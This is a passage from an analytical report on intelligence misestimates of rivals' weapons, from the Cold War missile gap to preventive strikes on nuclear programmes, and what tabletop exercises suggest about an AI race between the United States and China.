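He sent medium- and intermediate-range missiles, whose numbers American analysts had underestimated. In 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers for these missiles, but it eventually deployed 709. Garthoff says the analysts treated Europe and Asia as "peripheral" to the contest, whereas to Soviet leaders these regions were next door. Wohlstetter calculated that this underestimate roughly offset the overestimate of ICBMs for 1963, so the analysts had the Soviet missile total about right but misjudged what the missiles were for. According to Minval, a recent article in *Foreign Policy* compares American fears of Chinese AI with the missile gap and argues that Washington is again measuring the wrong thing.

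### A decade of low forecasts

After the Cuban crisis, American forecasts went from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. In March 1963, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported that the Soviets were "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority" but showed no sign of trying to match American numbers. The Soviet ICBM force levelled off at 209 launchers in the mid-1960s, then grew quickly. By 1971 it had reached the 1,450 that the Air Force had predicted for 1966.

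Wohlstetter tested the popular belief that Washington always exaggerated the Soviet threat. He compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, which American defence secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1971, with what the Soviet Union deployed. Most of the forecasts were ranges. The low end never exceeded the actual number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high end exceeded it only nine times. On average, the midpoint was 67 per cent of the actual number for ICBMs, 74 per cent for missiles on submarines and 77 per cent for medium bombers.

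These averages understate the error in forecasting the trend, because they include missiles already in place. Satellites could photograph new launch sites, which took about 18 months to finish, so analysts knew most of what would exist a year later. Their estimates of launchers already under construction averaged within 3 per cent of the truth. But the Soviets went on to start and finish, on average, three times as many new ICBMs as the secretaries had forecast.

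Wohlstetter offers two explanations for why officials underestimated Soviet forces. Embarrassment over the missile gap encouraged them to err in that direction. Many of them also believed that a state needed only enough missiles to destroy a few enemy cities, and they expected Soviet leaders to agree. McNamara said in 1965 that there was no indication that the Soviets wanted a force as large as the American one.

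These underestimates did not lead to a crisis. American spending on strategic weapons fell over the period, and in 1972 the two sides signed SALT I, which limited their missiles. One likely reason is that Washington discovered its errors gradually. Each year's satellite photographs showed more launchers than it had forecast, but never hundreds that it had missed entirely. A government that underestimates a rival's AI training methods may not have yearly evidence to correct its estimates.

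Wohlstetter's critics disputed the lesson he drew more than his arithmetic. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, he wanted to undermine SALT I and the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied that the superpowers were like apes on a treadmill and that the United States should show restraint and see whether the Soviets followed. The forecasts Wohlstetter examined begin in 1962, just after the missile gap, when forecasters were most likely to overcorrect for earlier high estimates. And if the Soviet build-up was partly a reply to McNamara's, which is consistent with Garthoff's criticism of the estimates, the high forecasts before 1962 helped make the later ones too low.

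### Team B

Wohlstetter's articles encouraged people who thought the CIA was complacent. William Colby, the agency's director, refused to let outsiders write a rival assessment, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. A panel of hard-line experts, Team B, then reviewed the same evidence as the agency's analysts. The panel criticized the analysts' judgment of Soviet aims more than their estimates of missile numbers. It accused them of ignoring the possibility that the Soviets believed they could "fight and win" a nuclear war (reprinted in *From the Archives*, National Institute for Public Policy, 2025).

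An encyclopedia article on *Team B* quotes Garthoff, who found after most of the records became public that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" were wrong. For example, the panel suggested that the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had fewer than half that many.

Other Americans made similar forecasts about missiles. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, and some projections had it reaching as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s (Podvig 2008, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*), but it never had half that many. American strategists feared a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy American ICBMs in their silos. Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear weapons, concludes on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008), that no such window existed.

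Several members of Team B later served in the Reagan administration, which spent more on strategic weapons and distrusted the arms agreements of the 1970s. Garthoff reports evidence that Soviet analysts considerably exaggerated the West's strength and its readiness to start a war, and that each side assumed in its estimates that the other would strike first. By 1983, relations were at their worst in 20 years. It is hard to separate the effect of the missile misjudgments from that of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the other quarrels of the time.

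### Fear of the Luftwaffe

Overrating the Soviet Union usually led Washington to buy more weapons. In the 1930s Britain overrated the German air force and became more cautious as well as better armed. In 1937 British planners expected 60 days of German bombing to kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. German air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire Second World War.

British planners had misjudged bombing as well as the Luftwaffe, assuming that bombers would always get through and that each ton of bombs would cause about 50 casualties. The historian Wesley Wark found that British intelligence underrated German air power in the first years of Hitler's rule, then became too pessimistic between 1936 and the Munich crisis of 1938. In September 1938 the Luftwaffe's own planners doubted that it could do decisive damage to Britain from airfields in Germany.

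Fearing German bombers, Britain built fighters and radar stations. At Munich, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain also agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain told his cabinet that while flying home from an earlier meeting with Hitler, he had looked down at London and imagined a German bomber on the same course. He had other reasons to avoid war, including public opinion and a weak army. Overestimating German air power helped to postpone war but did not prevent it. Historians still argue over whether Britain gained more from the extra year, in which it completed its air defences, than Germany did from the weapons and factories it took from the Czechs.

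Wohlstetter concluded that a government that overrates a threat may decide that resisting it is futile, as McNamara did when he argued against a large missile defence. An underestimate can instead encourage a government to resist. In the early 1950s, scientists who underrated long-range missiles and hydrogen bombs recommended an ambitious air defence system that might have looked pointless if they had foreseen both.

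### Attackers who underrated their victims

Germany's underestimation of the Soviet Union in 1941 led directly to war. German planners expected to defeat the Red Army within a few months. They had seen it struggle against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, they knew that Stalin had killed or imprisoned many of its officers, and they regarded the Soviet people as racially inferior. Their six-week victory over France, which had surprised many German generals, added to their confidence. In August 1941, seven weeks after the invasion began, the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

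An accurate estimate might have prevented the attack. The tank general Heinz Guderian had written before the war that the Soviet Union had 10,000 tanks. According to his memoirs, Hitler told him in August 1941 that he would not have started the war if he had believed that figure. But Guderian is not a neutral witness, and Hitler had wanted land in the east since the 1920s. British and American officers also expected a quick Soviet defeat, but this did not make their governments want to attack. Underestimating a victim's strength seems dangerous mainly when a government already wants something it could take by force.

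Hitler also thought time was against him, because the Red Army would recover and the United States might join the war. His beliefs match the combination Jervis describes, in which leaders exaggerate their present strength and expect their position to worsen.

Russia made a similar error in February 2022. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, who worked with Ukrainian officers and studied captured documents, found that Russia planned to defeat Ukraine in ten days and be ready to annex it by August. Within six weeks, Russian troops had abandoned their attempt to take Kyiv. Russian planners had overrated their own army and underrated both the Ukrainian army and ordinary Ukrainians' willingness to resist. Ukraine was the weaker state, and its government had no convincing way to show before the invasion how hard its people would fight.

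American intelligence agencies correctly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine but also thought Kyiv might fall within days. President Biden had already ruled out sending American troops, mainly because he feared war with a nuclear power, so the estimate had little effect on whether the United States would fight.

### Do arms races lead to war?

In several of these cases a misjudgement fed an arms race without producing a war. How worrying that is depends on whether arms races tend to end in war, which political scientists have tried to measure. Michael Wallace reported in 1979 on 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He identified arms races by multiplying the growth rates of the two sides' military spending. Arms races preceded 28 of the disputes, and 23 of those became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

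The gap between 82 per cent and 4 per cent was so wide that other scholars checked the counting. Erich Weede objected that Wallace had counted each world war as many separate wars between pairs of countries, so two events supplied most of his evidence. Paul Diehl recounted in 1983 with a different measure of military build-ups and fewer duplicates. He found that 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a build-up by both sides led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars followed no such build-up. Susan Sample compared the competing methods in 1997 and concluded that mutual build-ups made escalation more likely. In later work she found no such effect among great powers after 1945, when they had nuclear weapons.

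Even a strong correlation between arms races and war would leave the cause in doubt, because states that expect to fight each other have good reason to arm. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tried to account for this in 2005 by studying only long-standing rivals. War was still more likely between those in an arms race. Rivalry alone is therefore less likely to explain the link, though rivals may race hardest when they most expect war.

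Wohlstetter doubted that anyone had explained how spending on weapons leads to war. He argued that the risk of accidental war depends on how well states control and protect their weapons, which costs money, and that some of the most reckless plans for launching missiles on warning came from people who wanted small, cheap forces. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, 2026) think that whether faster military AI competition makes great-power war more likely will depend partly on whether the new technology favours attackers or defenders.

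These statistics suggest at most how dangerous racing is once it has begun. They don't measure misjudgement, since accurate views of each other can also lead two states to race.

### The cases together

| Who misjudged what | Estimate | Truth | Response | Did conflict come nearer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: German bombing, 1937–38 | 600,000 deaths in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war | Air defences; concessions at Munich | Postponed by a year |
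| Germany: Soviet army, 1941 | About 200 divisions | At least 360 | Invasion | War |
| United States: Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Hydrogen bomb; plans for a build-up | Calls for a preventive attack, which Truman rejected |
| United States: Soviet heavy bombers, 1955–57 | Up to 800 | At most 150, plus tankers | Faster B-52 production | No |
| United States: Soviet ICBMs, 1957–61 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 | Missile build-up; spy flights | U-2 crisis; possibly a part in the Cuban crisis |
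| United States: Soviet ICBMs, 1962–71 | On average, two thirds of the truth | 1,450 by 1971 | Falling strategic budgets | No |
| United States: Soviet ICBM warheads, 1970s | Up to 14,000 by the mid-1980s | Less than half | New build-up; distrust of arms agreements | More tension; effect hard to isolate |
| Russia: Ukraine, 2022 | Victory in ten days | Retreat from Kyiv within six weeks | Invasion | War |

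Both invasions began with the attacker underestimating its victim, while the Cold War overestimates led to spending and crises but no attack. But overestimates can also contribute to war. A mistaken belief about Iraq's weapons helped bring on the 2003 invasion, and estimates of Iran's nuclear progress have been used to justify force.

The table can't show how often either error leads to war, because its cases are famous for what followed, and people tend to forget alarms that led to nothing. Garthoff lists American overestimates of Soviet submarines, interceptors and aircraft carriers in the 1950s, none of which had much influence on policy. Analysts also underestimated the Soviet armed forces of 1952–53, which had nearly 6 million men rather than the estimated 4 to 4.5 million. The CIA worked this out only in 1956 and 1957, after the numbers had fallen again, so the underestimate never caused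 a sudden alarm.

Wars that did not happen are even harder to find. A government that overestimates its rival and drops a plan to attack may leave no record of the decision, and an attacker that underestimates its victim but wins anyway has little reason to look for its mistake. The known examples are therefore mostly attackers who failed, which may make underestimation look more closely tied to disaster than it is.

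## Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes and the estimates behind them

Nuclear programmes give a fuller record, because researchers have listed the states that planned an attack and held back as well as those that went ahead. These cases are also the closest evidence on military attack, the top rung of the ladder. A state building a bomb, like one building advanced AI, makes technical progress that outsiders can't easily see. Its rivals can strike, but fear that after some threshold it will be too late.

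### Which way the estimates erred

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery compared American intelligence estimates of 16 countries' nuclear programmes, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, with what those countries had achieved. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, the estimates were too high for nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the study, attributes the overestimates mainly to policy, and to a lesser extent to culture, organisations and institutions. Montgomery later developed the study with Adam Mount.

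Montgomery argues that estimates tend to follow the policy a government has already adopted. In the 1990s, when Washington had some contact with Pyongyang, American analysts expected North Korea to make a few plutonium bombs. After relations worsened in the early 2000s, they warned of a second programme to enrich uranium in centrifuges. In 2010 Montgomery wrote that the estimates "seem to track policy closely", and he doubted the second programme.

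Later evidence has weakened his example. In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, a plant that its engineers said contained 2,000 centrifuges. American analysts may still have exaggerated how far the work had got in 2002, but North Korea was plainly pursuing enrichment. Scholars who classify an old estimate as too high may be missing evidence that the country is still hiding.

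Alex Bollfrass, who searched American, British and German archives from the Cold War, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Montgomery. Writing for the political science website Good Authority, he reported that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for continental European agencies. He also reported that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, with the 2003 overestimate of Iraq a major exception. A third study, *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), covers American judgements of whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons.

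| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery, in Koch | 16 countries, 1940s to 1990s | Nine overestimated |
| Bollfrass, in Good Authority | American, British and German estimates in the Cold War | American and British estimates over 90 per cent right; most errors since the 1960s too low |
| *Learning to Predict Proliferation* | Close to 200 American assessments, 1957–66 | Close to 80 per cent of the testable ones right |

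Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Suppose American agencies write 20 estimates of one country, and 18 are right, but the last two, just before a crisis, are much too high. A study that gives each country one verdict could record an overestimate, while one that scores every estimate would record 90 per cent accuracy. The risk of war depends more on the estimates the president sees during the crisis than on the average, so Bollfrass's high score is less reassuring than it sounds.

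In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass compares how American, British and West German agencies followed India and Argentina, and finds that they habitually exaggerated the danger only when they expected an arms race. Days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, American agencies thought there was a better than even chance that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years, and that it could have about a dozen by 1970. India did not have such an arsenal for another two decades. American analysts were calmer about Argentina, which had no nuclear-armed rival next door, and they were mostly right about its intentions. If the pattern holds for AI, analysts who already describe the United States and China as racing are likely to exaggerate what either will do next.

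### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied which nuclear programmes other states attack. They collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration included a leader authorising force or asking another government to join a raid. Attacks and plans to attack were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two governments had different foreign policy interests.

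The link with past fighting is strong. Its coefficient in Fuhrmann and Kreps's model is 2.845, almost three times its standard error of 1.006. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures. This confirms the calculation, but not whether Fuhrmann and Kreps chose the right cases and classified them correctly.

None of the three conditions measures how close the country was to a bomb, or whether the attacker had judged this correctly, so the study can't show whether overestimation or underestimation leads to more attacks. It does suggest that governments look first at who is building the bomb. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* gives the example of Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was hostile to Israel. Israel didn't attack Algeria's reactors, partly because the two countries had never fought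 a major war. An error about an old enemy's progress is more likely to affect the decision to attack than the same error about a country with no such history.

Attacks in peacetime have been rare. In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Governments have more often considered a strike and decided against it:

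- The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994.
- Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor during the crisis of 1967.
- India considered raiding Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, approved one raid and called it off at the last minute.

In their statistical analysis, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation deterred attackers. Yet Fuhrmann writes that the United States did not attack China and North Korea partly because the likely consequences looked too severe, and that Indian officials worried about how other countries would react. Both can be true if such fears seldom stop a government from planning an attack but sometimes stop it from carrying one out.

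A state that attacks does better to attack early. The peacetime raids caused modest delays, and they worked when a bomb was still a long way off. When Israel struck Iraq and Syria, each had one main facility and neither was close to building a weapon. In Bas and Coe's model, the attacker waits until the rival seems about to get a bomb, but Israel had a practical reason to act sooner, since bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material. An attacker that wants to succeed therefore has to act early, when its evidence is weakest.

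Both raids also fit Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to break one. Israel is widely believed to be the only state in the Middle East with nuclear weapons, though it does not officially acknowledge having them.

### One rival and two presidents

Leaders with much the same intelligence can respond to it differently. Whitlark (2021), in *All Options on the Table*, argues that leaders' individual beliefs about nuclear weapons explain when they choose preventive force. Her best-documented comparison is between Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who both faced China's programme in the year before its first test.

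Kennedy expected the spread of nuclear weapons to be catastrophic and thought nobody could reliably deter a nuclear-armed Mao Zedong. His officials studied attacks with tactical nuclear weapons and raids by Taiwanese saboteurs. Johnson had more faith in deterrence and less interest in the subject, and he let China's test go ahead. In Whitlark's theory, as Volpe (2018) explains it in *Article Review 91*, a leader leaves force out of the discussion only if he or she is fairly relaxed about the spread of nuclear weapons in general and also thinks the particular country can be deterred.

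Volpe sees gaps in the comparison. Kennedy had already commissioned the studies, so Johnson had no need to order his own, and he may have decided that it was too late. After the test, a committee that Johnson appointed did examine military options. Views as relaxed as those Whitlark ascribes to Johnson were also uncommon in Washington. Under George H. W. Bush, even officials deeply worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, such as Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz, kept force against North Korea off the table because they feared discussing it would spoil their diplomacy. Whitlark's book also covers cases from Iraq, Pakistan and Syria, and it examines Israeli prime ministers as well as American presidents.

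The two presidents differed less about China's progress than about what a Chinese bomb would mean. American analysts slightly underestimated the progress. In August 1964 they thought China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but it tested one on 16 October. But Kennedy's overestimate of the consequences was the error that could have started a war. China built a small arsenal, promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and did not become the reckless nuclear power he feared.

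### Iraq from 1981 to 1991

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, monitored the reactor. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have made three, four or five bombs.

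For years, advocates of preventive force cited the Osirak raid as proof that such attacks work, because Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. If so, Israel overestimated how close the reactor would bring Saddam to a bomb, though it was right that he was interested in one.

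After the raid, France refused to help rebuild the reactor, so Iraq lost its easiest source of foreign technology. But an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that the attack set off a far more determined effort to build a weapon, and that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to do so. Its scientists had turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder but which they could do in secret, without French engineers or regular inspections. Outsiders could see less of this work than of the reactor, and they underestimated it.

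The size of that underestimate became clear after the Gulf War. When the bombing began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than 20. Fuhrmann notes that some sites survived the war because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were.

The sudden discovery that Iraq's nuclear programme had been greatly underestimated was the kind of event that people who fear underestimation worry about most. Nobody needed to attack Iraq in response, because it had just lost a war and had to accept inspectors, who dismantled the programme. The lasting response was better monitoring. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection rights in countries that accept it.

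### From the underestimate to the invasion

In a speech in August 2002, Cheney, by then vice president, used the earlier underestimate to argue for war. He recalled that analysts had told him before the Gulf War that Iraq was at least five and perhaps ten years from a bomb, and that it had turned out to be perhaps one year away. In October most American intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The United States invaded in March 2003. The investigators it then sent to look for the weapons concluded in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to revive it.

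Three official inquiries give some support to the claim that the first error caused the second. In Britain, Lord Butler's review (2004) found that analysts tended to overreact to their earlier errors, which risked making worst-case estimates the accepted view. The US Senate's intelligence committee (2004) found that American agencies presumed Iraq was still building weapons because of its weapons work and lies before 1991. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) gave the most direct account, reporting that the size of the 1991 mistake had shaken analysts, who were determined not to repeat it.

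The earlier surprise also made a lack of evidence less reassuring. In 1990 analysts had seen little sign of a large Iraqi programme, but one existed. When they again saw little in 2002, an official who asked for proof could be told that there had been none in 1990 either.

But the analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau knew the same history and dissented, saying that the evidence did not show an active effort to build a bomb. So the 1991 surprise did not force anyone to overestimate Iraq in 2002. Other causes mattered too:

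- Iraq had misled inspectors for years, and *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* attributes part of the overestimate to Saddam's deliberate vagueness, which he intended to deter Iran.
- Inspectors had left in 1998, so for four years analysts were mostly extrapolating from old evidence.
- American leaders already wanted to remove Saddam. The Silberman–Robb commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but its mandate did not cover how leaders used them.

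The last inspections could have corrected the estimate. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director told the United Nations Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began 13 days later. France and Germany, which had also suspected Iraq of hiding weapons, thought inspections should continue. An inflated estimate helped the American government justify the war and win votes for it, but a government that wanted to wait could have found good reasons to do so.

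The American mistake about Iraq also concerned its future capability, since the agencies did not believe it already had nuclear weapons. They did think North Korea might have one or two, and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. When the North Korean crisis resumed that same winter, President George W. Bush chose diplomacy. The contrast fits the bargaining models, in which a state attacks a rival it expects to become dangerous and is more careful with one it thinks already is. American leaders also underestimated how costly it would be to occupy Iraq, which made war look more attractive.

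### Other swings from one error to the other

American intelligence overestimated the Indian and Argentine nuclear programmes after being surprised by them, as it did with Iraq, but neither overestimate led to an attack. The agencies gave no warning of India's nuclear test in May 1974. That October they judged it more likely than not that India would arm itself, and they overestimated how soon it would turn its device into weapons. They also missed a secret enrichment plant that Argentina revealed in 1983. The following year they failed to notice that Argentina had abandoned much of its programme, and they were too pessimistic about whether it would accept inspections.

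An overestimate can make a government reluctant to act on a later estimate that is correct. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was secretly building. Bush's advisers were confident that it was a reactor but had little evidence of a weapons programme around it. After the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, Bush was unwilling to attack without that evidence, and he later wrote that bombing a country without warning "would create severe blowback". Both governments had judged the facility correctly, and Israel destroyed it itself.

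Analysts can also learn from a mistake without overcorrecting. According to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, American judgements of other countries' nuclear intentions were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, because the agencies learned from their early failures. The agencies made many predictions about many countries and could check them within a few years. With Iraq in 2002, the intelligence community had one famous failure and almost no way to check its estimates.

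North Korea is the best test of whether discovering an underestimate leads to war when the rival is already dangerous. When President Trump took office, he was reportedly told that he had at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. Six months later, in July 2017, it tested a missile that appeared able to reach the continental United States. Trump threatened "fire and fury", and officials discussed a limited strike. No strike followed, and in June 2018 he met Kim Jong Un in Singapore. North Korea had nuclear weapons by then, so a strike that failed to destroy them all could have been catastrophic.

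Bollfrass points out that American agencies had warned for decades that North Korea would be able to threaten the United States at about this time. Their timing was off by months, but they were right about the longer trend. He also thinks it matters when a threat is discovered. In 1962 the CIA found Soviet missiles in Cuba late, but before they were ready to fire, which probably made a peaceful outcome more likely. The United States did not have that advantage in the Korean crisis.

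### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because Iran had no history of open war with Israel or the United States. That changed in 2024, when Iran and Israel twice exchanged direct strikes, and in June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme.

The American and Israeli governments agreed about most of what inspectors could measure, but disagreed about what Iran was doing with its enriched uranium. The IAEA reported in May 2025 that Iran had about 409 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. By the agency's measure, that was enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons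 programme he suspended in 2003. When Israel attacked on 13 June, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within months.

The public argument was confusing partly because officials were estimating how long different steps would take. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for a first bomb in probably less than a week. Netanyahu said that making a bomb could take a few months or up to a year. American officials told CNN that Iran was up to three years from being able to build one and deliver it to a target. All three estimates could be correct, and leaders could choose the one that suited their policy.

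Much of the difference arose because outsiders have trouble detecting weapon assembly. Allison and Herzog explain that enriching uranium needs large facilities or gives off detectable traces, while scientists can assemble a weapon in small laboratories. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said after the Israeli attack that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. Israel argued that such proof would arrive too late to be useful.

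Trump sided with Netanyahu and said publicly on 20 June that Gabbard was wrong. The same day she said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to finish assembling one, which was compatible with her March testimony but emphasised the danger. Montgomery's claim that estimates follow policy fits this change of emphasis better than the agencies' underlying judgement, which contradicted the president. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a site at Isfahan.

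The strikes damaged the visible part of Iran's programme but made what remained harder to estimate, as had happened in Iraq after 1981. A leaked early American assessment put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild, and in July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where the highly enriched uranium was.

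On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger campaign that killed Khamenei. The Trump administration's reasons included Iran's missiles and its nuclear ambitions. In written testimony the next month, Gabbard stated that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. If that was right, any fear of imminent nuclear progress behind the second attack rested on an overestimate. But Iran still had knowledge and probably uranium, and leaders who expect a rival to rebuild eventually may attack even if they do not think it has started.

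Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists on the first day of its 2025 campaign, and had reportedly killed others years before. Researchers at Georgia Tech count at least four countries that have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national programmes. The people who build AI are also few and valuable, and a state may find it easier to identify the important researchers than the important data centres.

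### How far the analogy reaches

Nearly all the states that suffered these attacks were weaker than the attacker and had no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann lists few plans to attack nuclear-armed states. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during the border crisis of 1969, and Libya looked for partners to help it bomb Dimona after the Osirak raid. The only attempt came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during a war and missed. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, these cases are a better guide to them than Osirak is. They suggest restraint, although there are too few of them to give much confidence.

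Israel could also find and destroy its targets. Osirak and the Syrian reactor were single buildings without which the work could not continue as planned. Iran had spread its programme over several sites and put part of it under a mountain, and the attackers still disagreed about how much damage they had done. An AI developer can train models at many locations and copy a finished model to another country in hours. A strike on its data centres might slow the next model but would not eliminate the models it already has. Leaders who understand this have less reason to attack, but they may also conclude that an attack has to come before the model exists, when they know least about it.

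Estimates of AI are likely to be less accurate than estimates of nuclear programmes. Bollfrass found that Western agencies were less accurate about nuclear programmes that were large and complex, also produced civilian energy, or relied heavily on imports, and more accurate where inspectors had stronger powers. AI programmes are large, mostly civilian and, in China's case, partly dependent on foreign chips, and no country admits foreign inspectors to its AI laboratories. Even a crude equivalent of the IAEA would give governments some evidence from a source other than their own spies or their rival, if they were willing to wait for its findings.

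## What players do in exercises and experiments

To study how officials would respond to a crisis over a rival's AI programme, researchers have to invent one. Some run tabletop exercises, in which players act as leaders or advisers. Others run experiments, giving different information to randomly chosen groups and comparing their decisions. The exercises deal with AI directly but rarely show what caused a decision. Experiments can do this, but nearly all of them concern other weapons.

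### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in which players advise the American president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, the players discuss options prepared by their staffs, and the group recommends what to do. The exercise belongs to a series that, according to Rich Girven of RAND, had reached 52 two-hour sessions on nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders took part. Girven gives a total of more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players a session. If Two Moonshots drew groups of the usual size, roughly 80 people played it.

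In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for help.

The intelligence report concerns the rival's trend, not its present level. It could be wrong because the party has not made the decision, or because the party has made it but has no chance of meeting the deadline. Spies might settle the first point, but players had to judge for themselves whether anyone can build AGI in a year with that much money. In Girven's shorter account, China announces the programme, so Beijing might also be bluffing, as Khrushchev did about his missiles.

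The company's claim was no easier to judge, because a firm that wants public money has reason to exaggerate. If the claim was true, the United States was already ahead and the players had been alarmed about the wrong country.

Many of the responses players favoured were forms of racing. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for ways to give AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more about steps that might help American AI at the cost of stability between the United States and China. How seriously players took such steps depended on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage, and what kind. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling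 behind China were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion on paper that beliefs about the technology matter a great deal to whether a state considers force, but the exercise gives that idea only modest support. Every group received the same report about China, so differences between players could only come from what they already believed. If half the groups had read that China was three years from AGI, the estimate might have mattered just as much. Players may also have found the idea of a first-mover advantage convincing because they already favoured a tough line on China.

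The players wanted to know more about advanced AI both at home and abroad. They asked for a government that could check technical claims and quickly work out whether a lead in AGI would last. Better spying on China would meet only part of that need. The aggressive players' wish to skip normal procedures is also worrying, because those procedures would give a sceptical agency the chance to dispute the estimate.

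### A game with rivals who answer back

Players in Two Moonshots act only for the United States. Intelligence Rising adds opponents. Facilitators had run the game 43 times over four years when its developers published their findings in 2024. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams typically play governments such as the United States and China as well as technology companies. Uncertainty about a rival comes mainly from the other players, whose intentions a team has to work out from what they say and do.

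The developers found that a race "generally" emerges between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that see themselves as falling behind "sometimes" use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, although each had strong reasons to compete. The developers drew these lessons from facilitators' observations across the games, and they reported no rates of racing or attack more precise than words like "generally" and "sometimes".

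The finding about military action is still the best evidence from any exercise that fear of a stronger rival can lead a follower to use force. Burdette and Demelash thought that a leader protecting its monopoly was the more likely attacker. Both could be true, because followers in a game don't have to live through the retaliation, and some will attack in the last hour because they have run out of other ways to win. The finding also doesn't show that the attackers had overestimated their rivals, since a government that thinks it is falling behind may be right.

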